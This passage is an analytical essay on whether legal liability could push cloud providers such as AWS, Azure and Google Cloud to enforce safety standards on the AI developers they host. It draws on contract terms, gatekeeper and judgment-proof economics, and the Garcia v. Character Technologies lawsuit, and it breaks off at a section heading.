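# Whether Liability Can Make Cloud Providers Enforce Safety Standards on the AI Developers They Host

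## What cloud providers supply, see and owe

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and related services from their data centres. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AI developers rent from them because training and running an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few developers can pay for the hardware and buildings up front. Some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run their own data centres, and Google is both a frontier developer and a cloud provider. But much of the most advanced AI work runs on machines the developer does not own.

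A cloud provider is an intermediary, a firm whose service other people use to act and which can watch them or cut them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should use this position by giving providers legal duties to secure AI systems, keep records of very large users, verify what those users do and, in some cases, refuse service to rule-breakers. That is direct regulation. Liability would pursue a similar end by making the provider pay, or answer in court, when a customer's model does harm, and would leave the provider to work out which safety practices to demand. How well that could work depends a good deal on what the provider supplies.

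### Three kinds of service

The most basic service is renting out computing hardware, or "infrastructure as a service". The provider supplies chips, storage and network connections. Here the customer is a hosted developer (an AI company that trains or runs its models on a provider's machines), which brings the software and data. The developer has full control of the model, including its training data, tests and release date. It also deals with the end users. Under its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) does not provide "any support or services to End Users" unless it has agreed otherwise.

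A cloud provider that rents out raw machines sees little of what happens on them. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably tell large-scale training from everyday use of a model, and can measure the computing power a job uses. But they think that without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot confirm which data went in or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. AWS also promises not to look at customers' content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law.

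On a managed platform, the provider also supplies software that sets up the machines, schedules training jobs, adapts existing models and connects the result to an application. The customer still decides what model to make and deals with the users. Contracts mostly give the provider no say over the model, even though its tools do part of the work. For example, customers of AWS's Amazon Bedrock service can adapt an existing model with their own data. In its Service Terms, AWS (2026) grants them "exclusive use of your customized model" and undertakes not to access it except to run the service or obey the law.

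The provider's role changes most when it offers another company's finished model through its own interface. On Azure OpenAI, for example, customers get Azure's security while "running the same models as OpenAI", according to Microsoft's *Data and Privacy*. Control is split among three parties. The developer trained the model, and the cloud provider hosts it and can filter what passes through. The paying customer, usually an application builder such as a bank with a chatbot, writes the model's instructions and deals with the end user. On Bedrock, AWS reserves the right to run "automated abuse detection mechanisms" that look for breaches of its own rules and the model developer's.

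Someone harmed by such a model could more plausibly call the cloud provider a seller than if the provider had only rented out the hardware. AWS's contracts, however, class outside models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", and *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names the developer AI21 Labs as the seller of AI21's models. The brand on the bill also doesn't show whose machines did the work. When customers use Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes their content "outside of AWS in a location of their choosing", while AWS arranges the invoicing.

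### How a customer's conduct can cost the provider

Suppose a hosted developer's model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital looks for a company that can pay.

A party harmed by a hosted developer's AI might sue the cloud provider for negligence. It would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, that the provider failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. Duty is likely to be the hardest element to prove, since courts are generally reluctant to hold one firm responsible for what another, independent firm does. Under strict product liability, whoever makes or sells a defective product pays for the injury, however careful they were. The dispute would then be over whether rented computing is a product or a service, and whether the defect was in anything the provider supplied.

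Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong. Aiding and abetting, the form that comes up most often with online services, requires knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Chaudhry, in *AI and digital governance*, recounts *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of a victim of the 2015 Paris attacks sued over Islamic State videos on YouTube. The US Supreme Court found no viable claim that Google had aided and abetted the group. The knowledge requirement gives providers a reason not to inspect their customers, because a claimant can later use what they learn against them.

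A regulator can fine a provider for breaching a duty without any victim going to court. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already have such duties under laws on child sexual abuse material, data protection and terrorist content. A provider can also lose money without a legal claim if a scandal drives away other customers, or if the developer collapses and stops paying its bills. If the provider owns shares in the developer, it loses on those too.

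Three older laws shield online services from part of this liability. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and the service keeps that protection when it removes material in good faith. Chaudhry explains that it is unsettled how far this protection covers generative AI, because the system and the user both contribute to the output.

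Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 limits what four classes of online service owe for their users' copyright infringements. This protection is a safe harbour, which means a service keeps it only while it meets stated conditions. The main condition is that the service responds when a copyright owner notifies it of infringing material.

Since the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, EU law has exempted hosts from liability for users' content if they have no actual knowledge of illegal activity or remove the content once they become aware of it. The newer Digital Services Act keeps this hosting exemption and adds duties.

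Legislators wrote all three liability shields with users' posts, files and messages in mind. A defamatory paragraph from a chatbot is at least the same kind of material, but a model's attack on a hospital network is not, and it would be rash to assume that the shields cover it.

### How contracts move the exposure

A provider can try to pass on to its customers whatever responsibility the law leaves with it. It starts with an acceptable use policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with the service. AWS's current policy (2021) predates ChatGPT and fits on a page. It prohibits use "for any illegal or fraudulent activity" and attacks on the "security, integrity, or availability" of other people's systems. Google Cloud's list of prohibited uses is longer and includes non-consensual explicit imagery. It applies to customers' use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some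 independence. Microsoft tells its Azure OpenAI customers that they "must comply with the Code of Conduct at all times".

Neither the AWS policy nor Google's requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The closest clause says that AWS, in deciding whether a customer broke the rules, may consider "the policies and processes you have in place" to prevent prohibited activity. A provider that wanted to demand safety practices could build on that clause, and AWS already has the contractual power to enforce such demands. It can ask customers for materials "to verify your compliance", suspend a customer at once if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "could subject us" to liability, or end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. It is unclear whether providers have a reason to use these powers.

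Copyright offers a small hint of what a reason can do. AWS states that it terminates "the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances", which follows the wording of a condition in the copyright safe harbour almost exactly. Congress attached a price to ignoring repeat infringers, and the rule turned up in the contract. (Whether a provider then applies such a rule with any energy is a separate matter.)

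A liability cap limits what the provider owes its own customer. AWS caps this at the amount the customer paid for the relevant service "during the 12 months before the liability arose", and Google Cloud's terms use the same twelve-month measure. A developer that paid $2 million for a service in the year before a failure could recover at most $2 million. The cap binds only the provider and its customer, so it doesn't limit what a hospital that never signed the contract can claim from AWS.

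The provider protects itself against claims by outsiders with an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay another party's legal losses. AWS customers agree to "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" the company against third-party claims over "your or any End Users' use of the Services". Suppose the hospital wins $50 million from AWS. AWS can claim the full amount from the developer, because indemnity payments are exempt from the cap. A developer with enough money therefore bears the whole cost, but if it has only $5 million, AWS bears the other $45 million.

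An indemnity therefore protects the provider most when the customer is wealthy and least when the customer could not pay for the harm. These are standard terms, but the largest AI developers very likely negotiate their own, which may give the provider less protection.

### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

Providers also indemnify customers, mainly for intellectual property claims. AWS promises to defend customers, without any cap, against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes someone's rights. As of May 2026, its list of covered services includes Amazon's own models and products but none of the outside models on Bedrock. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from an automated tracker of contract terms, shows that three more AWS services joined the list in August. The foundation models on Google Cloud's equivalent list are also Google's own, including Gemini, Imagen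 and Veo. AWS withdraws its protection from customers who "fail to enable available filters and other tools", and Google Cloud offers its protection on the assumption that the customer is "following responsible AI practices".

Microsoft goes further, since its Customer Copyright Commitment extends to models that OpenAI developed, when customers use them through Azure. Microsoft promises to defend these customers against copyright suits over the output and to pay any adverse judgment, if they have put the required safeguards in place. The list of safeguards in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* is unusually specific.

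A firm that sells a writing assistant based on Azure OpenAI must give the model a metaprompt, a standing instruction that accompanies whatever the user types, directing it to prevent copyright infringement. The firm must also test the assistant for output that copies other people's material, for instance by guided red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output). It must deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction" and keep a report of the test results. Finally, it must run two of Microsoft's filters in blocking mode, one that detects protected text and one that detects jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Code generators may let the filter label protected code instead of blocking it, provided that the customer complies with the licence the label cites. For image generation, Microsoft requires only the metaprompt and the testing.

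If a publisher sues the firm, the firm passes the claim to Microsoft and must "demonstrate compliance with all relevant requirements", including the report. If the firm had switched off the text filter, it isn't covered. If it used the asynchronous filter, which can flag text after the event, the commitment doesn't cover the flagged text, under a rule that took effect in May 2024. JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report* records that customers who deliberately tried to generate infringing material aren't covered either, and TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* notes that trademark claims are excluded. Microsoft can add requirements, generally on six months' notice, though those for a new model or service can apply from its launch.

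In this case, a cloud provider has taken on a risk from its customers' products and asked for concrete technical safeguards in exchange. The case is about as easy as one could design. Microsoft supplies the filters, so compliance is largely a matter of turning on a setting, whereas no provider has a filter that can establish that a new frontier model will not help someone attack a hospital. Microsoft asks for the test report only after a claim arrives, so a firm that expects no lawsuit can skip the testing with little risk. Microsoft also took on the liability voluntarily, to reassure customers worried about copyright. The commitment does not cover a hosted developer that trains its own model on rented Azure machines.

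Whether liability could produce anything comparable for frontier safety turns on three questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Is the provider exposed? A statutory shield, the absence of a duty of care, or an indemnity from a customer with deep pockets may leave it with nothing to lose.
2. Can the provider judge safety? It may face a large bill and still be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, particularly if it rents out raw machines and has promised not to look inside them.
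3. Does the provider's interest match the public's? Even a provider with money at stake and the skill to judge might find it cheaper to drop a lawful customer than to examine one, or to avoid learning anything that a court could later call knowledge.

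## When liability makes a supplier police its customers

Holding a cloud provider liable for its customers' accidents improves safety only where the customers' own liability fails to make them careful. In the simplest economic model, which assumes that a company can pay for every accident it causes and expects to, the company will spend on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, so its own liability is enough.

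### Developers with too little to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how liability affects a party that is "judgment-proof", meaning it could not pay in full for the harm it may cause. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose that a hosted developer's model could cause $1 billion of harm. The chance of this is 2% a year, and the developer could cut it to 1% by spending $4 million a year on safety. The spending would reduce expected harm from $20 million to $10 million, so it is well worth making. But the developer has only $100 million in assets. Halving the risk of losing them saves it $1 million a year, and it will not spend $4 million to save $1 million. (The figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a real model.)

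In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *ℓ* the loss and *y* the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)ℓ*, but a risk-neutral injurer with assets below *ℓ* minimises *x + p(x)y*. This difference distorts both how much care the developer takes and whether it runs the model at all. The careless developer expects to pay $2 million a year, which is 2% of its assets, so it will run any model worth more than $2 million a year to it, although the expected harm is $20 million a year.

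Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, care only halves the developer's expected bill, so the developer would need $400 million in assets for care to save it $4 million. Under negligence, $200 million is enough because care removes the bill. At $100 million, neither rule gives the developer enough reason to take care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, which revisits Shavell's model, reverses his ranking for cases where care costs money instead of effort, so it would be unwise to rely much on the difference between the rules.

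One remedy Shavell considered was to extend liability to another party that has a relationship with the injurer. He required that this party have assets of its own at stake and be able to control what the injurer does.

### A provider that can pay

If the cloud provider is liable for the $900 million that the developer cannot cover, halving the risk saves the provider $9 million a year. An indemnity from the developer would leave that exposure roughly the same, because the developer could not pay it. The developer will put $1 million towards safety, which is what the safety work is worth to it. The provider has to cover the other $3 million, perhaps through a discount on computing, and spends $1 million on an audit to confirm that the developer did the work. The provider therefore enforces the safety standard, because doing so costs it $4 million a year and saves it $9 million.

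The result depends on the audit being cheap and informative. The provider would still enforce if the audit cost $5 million, but not $7 million. It would also stop enforcing if doing so led to real safety work less than about 44% of the time, because the expected saving would then fall below $4 million.

Lawyers call a firm in this position a gatekeeper: it can stop misconduct by refusing its cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign the accounts. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but might be able to prevent it. Later writers usually take four conditions from his article:

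1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties that the law can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private reason to step in.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever other suppliers it could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

The judgment-proof developer meets the first condition. The second probably holds too, since protecting its reputation is unlikely to be worth $4 million a year to a provider for each risky customer. The other two are much more doubtful for cloud computing. A developer that dislikes one provider's demands may be able to rent elsewhere, and a provider that rents out raw machines cannot see whether a safety test took place. The example assumes that the provider can find out reliably for $1 million.

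It also assumes that the provider would certainly have to pay. If courts would instead hold it liable with probability *q*, whether or not it had audited the developer, the saving from enforcement falls to *9q* million dollars while the cost stays at $4 million. The provider then enforces only if *q* exceeds about 0.44. If the law on cloud liability is so unsettled that the provider's lawyers put the chance of losing at one in three, the provider won't enforce, even though it could owe $900 million.

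### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Many rules make an intermediary liable only if it knew about the wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting, the US copyright safe harbour for hosts and the EU's hosting exemption all work this way. Under these rules, a provider's chance of being liable depends on whether it looked for wrongdoing.

Suppose a provider that never inspects its customer has a 5% chance of being held liable after a disaster, because the victims can't prove that it knew anything. If it audits the customer, its files will contain a report on the model's dangers, and the chance rises to 60%. Without an audit, its expected liability is $0.9 million a year (a 2% chance of disaster × a 5% chance of liability × $900 million). With an audit and the safety work, the chance of disaster falls to 1%, but expected liability rises to $5.4 million. Enforcement costs another $4 million, for a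 total of $9.4 million, so the provider saves $8.5 million a year by not auditing.

A 60% chance of liability would have been enough to make the provider enforce if it had applied in both cases. Write *q*₀ for the chance of liability without an audit and *q*₁ for the chance with one. The provider enforces when

18*q*₀ − 9*q*₁ > 4.

So a legislator can encourage audits by raising the risk of not inspecting or lowering the risk of inspecting. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which raises *q*₀. But with *q*₁ at 0.6, the provider would inspect only if *q*₀ exceeded 0.52, and deliberate ignorance is hard to prove when a provider has a plausible business reason for not inspecting.

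Knowledge rules discourage excessive censorship, because an internet host that must remove only what it knows to be illegal has little reason to remove anything else. But Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, objected that these rules also give the host a reason to stay ignorant, and cited a report that eBay avoided screening auctions in advance for that reason.

The problem is probably worse for AI models than for the web pages he had in mind. A host that discovers a libellous page can avoid liability by deleting it. But if a provider audits a model, pays for better safeguards and still finds a 1% chance of disaster, it can stop knowingly hosting that risk only by dropping the customer.

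Hamdani's remedy combined two duties. Regulations would set how much monitoring a host must do, and a host that did less would be liable for the harm even if it did not know of the illegal material. A host would also be liable if it knew of illegal material and left it up.

### Why a liable provider drops useful customers

Strict liability avoids the knowledge problem because the provider pays whether or not it checked the developer. It also gives the provider a reason to work out how much checking is worthwhile, so courts don't have to. But a provider that is certain to be held strictly liable still expects to pay $9 million a year after the developer has done everything asked of it. Enforcement adds $4 million, so the customer costs the provider $13 million a year. At the current price, the provider loses money on any such customer that brings in less than that in profit before these costs.

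The provider should drop some of those customers. Running this model carefully costs society $15 million a year: $5 million for safety work and the audit, and $10 million in remaining expected harm. If the model's total benefit is less than that, nobody should run it. But the provider compares its $13 million with its own profit, not with the total benefit. Suppose a model that reads medical scans is worth $50 million a year to hospitals and patients but earns the provider only $5 million in profit. Because $5 million is less than $13 million, the provider gains by dropping the model, even though society would be better off keeping it.

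This is over-enforcement, which means refusing lawful and useful customers or content to avoid liability. Hamdani traced it to intermediaries capturing only part of the value of what they police, and gave this example. A website owner posts photographs worth 200 each to her. One in ten infringes copyright and causes 1,000 in harm. She can choose between two screening tools, each costing 20 per photograph. Tool A catches half of the infringing photographs and rejects no lawful ones. Tool B catches 60% but also rejects a tenth of the lawful ones.

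An owner who runs her own server and pays for all the harm chooses tool A because it leaves her with 120 per photograph, compared with 110 for tool B. If she hires a hosting company for a flat fee and the company bears the liability, the company chooses tool B because its own expected cost is 60 per photograph with tool B and 70 with tool A, and it loses nothing when a lawful picture disappears. Nine lawful pictures in every hundred posted then disappear because the wrong party chooses the tool.

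Something like this happened at Yale in 2000, when the band Metallica sued the university because students were sharing music through Napster over its network. Yale promptly blocked the service, and Hamdani observed that the students bore at least part of the burden.

The photographer and the hosting company might solve this by bargaining. She would gain 20 per photograph from tool A and the company would lose only 10, so she could pay it to use that tool. Hamdani thought that such bargains often fail in practice, because the customer must be able to see which screening policy the host follows and prove a breach in court. Competition also helps, since customers avoid a host that removes too much. So does a fee that rises with the customer's success, and Hamdani's example was auction sites, which take a share of each sale.

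Cloud providers look more like auction sites than flat-fee hosts, since they charge by use and earn more as a customer grows. A frontier developer also has good lawyers and can negotiate over a single large contract. A small developer on standard terms brings in less revenue and has little room to negotiate, so over-enforcement would probably fall mostly on small customers.

The opposite problem is that a provider may be too lenient with its largest customers. Suppose a developer brings the provider $200 million in profit a year. If liability is certain, enforcement is worth $5 million a year to the provider, but only while it raises the chance of losing the account by less than about 2.7 percentage points. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this financial dependence on clients among the recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability. A liable provider could therefore refuse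 small customers and leave its biggest ones alone, even though the biggest ones are likely to have the most capable models.

### Raising the price instead

The provider can charge more to a customer that costs it $13 million instead of dropping it. If the medical-scan developer can pay another $8 million a year, the provider keeps the account and the model stays available to society. Price increases can even be beneficial, because they close down models that are worth less than the harm they risk. But they do not help a developer whose users get most of the benefit and pay little for it, such as a university group that gives its model away.

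A price increase also works badly when the provider can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose two developers have $100 million each, and the provider expects to pay $9 million a year for the one that already takes care and $18 million for the one that doesn't. If it can't tell which is which, it may charge each the average, $13.5 million. The careful developer then pays $4.5 million too much and has more reason to leave than the careless one. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani 2003) makes the related point that higher fees might "drive out only law-abiding clients". Hamdani also expected liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients, so the overall effect depends on how well monitoring works.

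Economists have studied this problem most closely for banks that lend to polluting companies. Like a cloud provider, a bank supplies something its customer can't easily do without and sees only part of what the customer does. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) modelled a lender, a possible victim and a company that may be unable to pay the damages it owes, and found that making the lender fully liable can cause more accidents.

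The lender passes its expected liability on through a higher interest rate. The borrower then keeps less of the profit when nothing goes wrong, so it has less to lose from an accident and takes less care. A richer developer shows how this could happen in cloud computing. Suppose its business is worth $450 million and a disaster would wipe out all of it. Taking care costs $4 million a year and saves the developer $4.5 million a year in expected losses, so it does so without any prompting. Now suppose the provider becomes liable for the rest of the harm. It cannot observe how much care the developer takes, so it raises its charges regardless, by enough to reduce the value of the business to $390 million. Care now saves the developer only $3.9 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer stops paying for it.

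Pitchford's result depends on conditions that may not hold here. In a reply to comments on his paper, Pitchford (2001) accepted that the perverse effect is weaker when the creditor is wealthy and has bargaining power. The largest cloud providers have plenty of both when they deal with small developers, but perhaps less bargaining power with OpenAI or Anthropic. There is also some evidence that creditors with more at stake push borrowers to reduce harm. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that certain toxic releases fell after a US court ruling exposed lenders to larger potential losses.

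Boyer and Laffont (1994), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, showed that the effects of making a bank fully liable depend on what it knows about the company it lends to. If the bank has full information, full liability leads it to take proper account of the environmental risk. If it can't tell good risks from bad ones beforehand, full liability leads to too little investment. If it can't observe the company's care, full liability stops too many projects, and companies whose projects go ahead still take too little care too often.

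Both papers favour partial liability. Pitchford found that a minimum equity requirement, which makes the owners invest more of their own money, can be equally efficient, though partial liability can bring the victim more money from the lender. Boyer and Laffont warned that the liability needed to produce proper care is sometimes so high that no bank would finance the project.

In the running example, a provider liable for half of the $900 million still enforces, because spending $4 million on enforcement cuts its expected liability by $4.5 million. It needs $8.5 million in profit to keep the customer, down from $13 million under full liability. If its share falls below about 44%, it stops enforcing. Partial liability can therefore reduce over-enforcement without losing the safety work, but only within a range that legislators would have to estimate without knowing the actual figures.

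*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* proposes letting gatekeepers in securities fraud cases agree to a percentage limit on their strict liability and disclose it publicly. A cloud provider free to choose its own limit would have a motive to pick less than 44%, so the law would need to set a minimum.

### Which rule works best

Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics can show how to hold platforms accountable for harm while preserving their social benefits, and they see advances in AI as a reason to design better rules soon. The right design depends partly on who the victims are. If the people at risk are the platform's own users and understand the danger, they will pay less for an unsafe service, which gives the platform some incentive to make it safer. A hospital that an intruder attacks with a model's help had no chance to bargain over the price, so protecting bystanders like it depends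 much more on the legal rule.

The table applies four kinds of rule to the original developer with $100 million. For negligence, it assumes courts always recognise proper care. It includes two versions of a safe harbour, one that requires real checks and one that requires only $0.2 million of paperwork.

| Rule | Provider's yearly cost if it does nothing | Yearly cost if it audits and enforces | What the provider does | Profit it needs to keep the customer |
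|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $18m | $13m | Enforces | $13m |
| Negligence | $18m | $4m | Enforces | $4m |
| Knowledge-based liability | $0.9m | $9.4m | Does not look | $0.9m |
| Safe harbour for real checks | $18m | $4m | Enforces | $4m |
| Safe harbour for paperwork | $18m | $4m | Files the paperwork for $0.2m | $0.2m |

Negligence works well here because a careful provider owes nothing, so it gains a lot by enforcing and loses little by keeping the customer. The provider would enforce even if courts caught a careless one only a quarter of the time. But victims bear the remaining $9 million a year that the developer cannot cover. A model worth $10 million a year to society might therefore stay online, even though running it carefully costs society $15 million a year.

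The assumption about courts is also optimistic. To apply a negligence rule, a court must decide what a competent cloud provider would have asked of a frontier developer, but no settled standard exists. If courts wrongly blamed a careful provider one time in three, its yearly cost would rise from $4 million to $7 million. Some providers would respond by dropping customers, as they would under strict liability.

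Under a duty with a safe harbour, the provider knows in advance what it must do, which removes much of the uncertainty if the people writing the conditions know which checks reduce risk. Hamdani noted that regulators need to know the harm, what monitoring costs, how well monitoring works and how it affects legitimate activity. Courts need much the same information, but they can adjust the standard as the technology changes, while a written rule can be out of date by the time a court applies it.

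The paperwork version fails because a provider can qualify for the safe harbour for $0.2 million without reducing the danger, so it has no reason to spend $4 million on checks that would. Tuch mentions the general problem that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent their clients' wrongdoing. Providers face the same temptation under strict liability. If $1 million in legal restructuring could cut the provider's chance of having to pay from certainty to 5%, its total cost would fall to $1.9 million without any safety work.

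### Insurance, rival providers and very large harms

In principle, an insurer could replace the provider in checking whether the developer takes care. If the law made the developer buy $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $20 million a year without care and $10 million with it, so the developer would spend $4 million on care to save $10 million in premiums. But this works only if the insurer can observe the developer's care and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the developer has no financial reason to take care, a problem called moral hazard. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't judge how well the company trains its operators, the company may train them less than it would without insurance.

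The developer is also unlikely to buy such a policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never bear. If the provider insures its own $900 million exposure, its reason to check the developer likewise depends on what the insurer can see. Feess and Hege, in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, modeled the case where monitoring is possible but costly. Ordinary strict liability and lender liability both led to too little care, while compulsory cover, from an insurer or through a lender's guarantee, could produce the best outcome under some conditions.

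A simpler remedy is to let only developers with enough assets take the risk. In the example, a minimum of $400 million would make the developer careful under strict liability. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warned that such requirements can exclude some parties undesirably. A company with $100 million might easily afford the $14 million a year that careful operation would cost without an outside audit, but the rule would exclude it because it couldn't pay $1 billion at once.

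Enforcement is harder when there are several providers. If one of them is beyond the reach of the courts, a developer can threaten to move there, so the liable provider has to cover the missing $3 million instead of demanding the work. If a developer spreads one model across three liable providers that share liability equally, each faces $300 million of it. An improvement that costs $4 million would save each provider $3 million, so none would pay for it alone, even though together they would save $9 million. They could agree to share one audit, but each would prefer the others to pay. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticised the earlier literature on securities fraud for overlooking this kind of interdependence.

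The provider can be judgment-proof as well. Amazon or Microsoft could pay $900 million, but a smaller company renting out AI chips might have only $300 million. Enforcing would save it $3 million a year, which is less than enforcement costs, so it would behave much as the developer did. Even the largest provider is in this position if the possible harm is large enough, because it can lose no more than everything it has, whether a catastrophe does $10 trillion or $100 trillion in damage.

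Some harms never lead to damages, because victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model or the loss may be spread so thinly that nobody sues. If victims could recover only $500 million of the $1 billion, the provider would be liable for $400 million after the developer had paid its share. Enforcement would then save the provider $4 million, the same amount it costs. If a disaster killed a large part of the population, it is hard to see who would sue or what a judgment would be worth.

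A duty to carry out checks can still work in these cases if the law punishes the failure to check. Hamdani compared this to alcohol sales, where a shop that fails to ask for identification faces a penalty even if the customer turns out to be an adult. If a regulator inspected a quarter of providers each year, a fine of more than $16 million for skipping the checks would make it worthwhile for a provider to spend $4 million on enforcement, even if no accident occurred and no victim sued. Shavell's reservation about direct regulation still applies. Such a duty works only as well as the regulator can choose the right precautions, and a developer that complies does not pay for the harm that remains.

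## Google sued over a cloud customer's chatbot

Liability gives a cloud provider a reason to check its customers only if a court might hold it responsible for them. The closest a US court has come to doing so is probably *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had been using a chatbot app called Character.AI. She sued both the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which supplied that company with computing power and had several other ties to it. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims against both companies go ahead.

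The companies had asked her to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. At that stage, a US judge takes the claimant's allegations as true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim, so she did not find that either company had done anything wrong. The facts below are therefore Garcia's account, which no court ever tested.

### Google's ties to Character Technologies

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. Its users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and sometimes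 therapists.

Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and, according to his mother, was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of them.

In May 2023, Character Technologies made a deal with Google Cloud for the chips that run its model, including TPUs, which Google designs for machine learning. In exchange, Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can later turn into shares. In August 2024, some months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google rehired both founders and several of their colleagues and withdrew the note.

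Google was the founders' former employer, the alleged source of the model, the cloud supplier, a creditor and eventually a licensee. Few cloud providers have so many ties to a customer, so it is hard to tell how much of the ruling would apply to a company that only rented out servers.

### Google as the supplier of a component

Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. This claim depended on the app being a product, and the companies said it was a service. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave users a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

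Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. Even if the component was sound, its maker can be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Judge Conway would have rejected the claim if Garcia had meant only that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She compared that to a generic drug manufacturer copying another company's label, which does not make the other company a supplier of parts. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google".

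At the next step, the cloud deal served as evidence that Google had substantially participated in integrating its technology. According to the complaint, Character Technologies needed Google's infrastructure to build and maintain the app, which could not have existed without Google's chips. Judge Conway thought this considerable involvement supported the claim. She contrasted it with an earlier case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found no substantial participation and observed that most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

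The alleged defect was the chatbots' humanlike manner, which Garcia said had led her son to attach too much meaning to their words.

On this reasoning, the component was the model, and the chips only helped to show how closely Google had worked on the app. A provider that rents machines to a developer with its own model has supplied no such component, unless a court treats the computing itself as one. Goldman, a law professor, read the order in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* as suggesting that any company whose language model others build into their products could be strictly liable for the harm those products cause. That would include Google and Amazon when they offer their own models through their clouds.

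Judge Conway also let Garcia's negligence claims proceed, even though duty of care is usually the weakest part of a claim against a supplier. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. She did not discuss Google separately on this point, although Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. If the case had gone to trial, Google would very likely have contested whether a cloud supplier could control that risk.

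### What Google knew

The aiding and abetting claim may be more useful against an ordinary cloud provider, because it does not require the provider to have supplied any part of the product. The claim against Google depended on what Google knew and how much it helped.

Florida requires actual knowledge, so a defendant that was careless, or even reckless, in failing to find out is not liable. In one bank case that the Florida district court cited, an appeals court held that ignoring red flags on a customer's account does not amount to knowledge. In another, *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, the bank's own fraud investigator had examined the accounts of a man running a Ponzi scheme and quickly concluded that the activity was unusual. The claimant argued that this investigation showed the bank knew of the fraud, and the appeals court found the argument plausible. A bank that investigates a suspicious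 customer and keeps the account is therefore easier to sue than one that never investigates. Hamdani had objected to the same incentive not to investigate in rules for internet hosts.

Google's employees had studied the dangers that its language models posed to users. Garcia alleged that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that Character Technologies had built its app on LaMDA. Judge Conway therefore found it plausible that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

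None of that knowledge came from hosting. A provider that had never worked on its customer's model and had promised not to inspect the customer's data would have no such reports in its files, but an audit would produce some.

The inference was also fairly weak, because Google could have known in 2021 that LaMDA had problems without knowing in 2023 that another company's app still had them. Goldman pointed out that the judge could not yet consider anything Google did about the problems after 2021, or any changes Character Technologies made after the founders left. Google might have believed that someone had fixed the problems. Evidence of that could have defeated the claim at summary judgment, the later stage when a judge reviews the evidence to decide whether a trial is needed.

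### When renting out chips counts as substantial assistance

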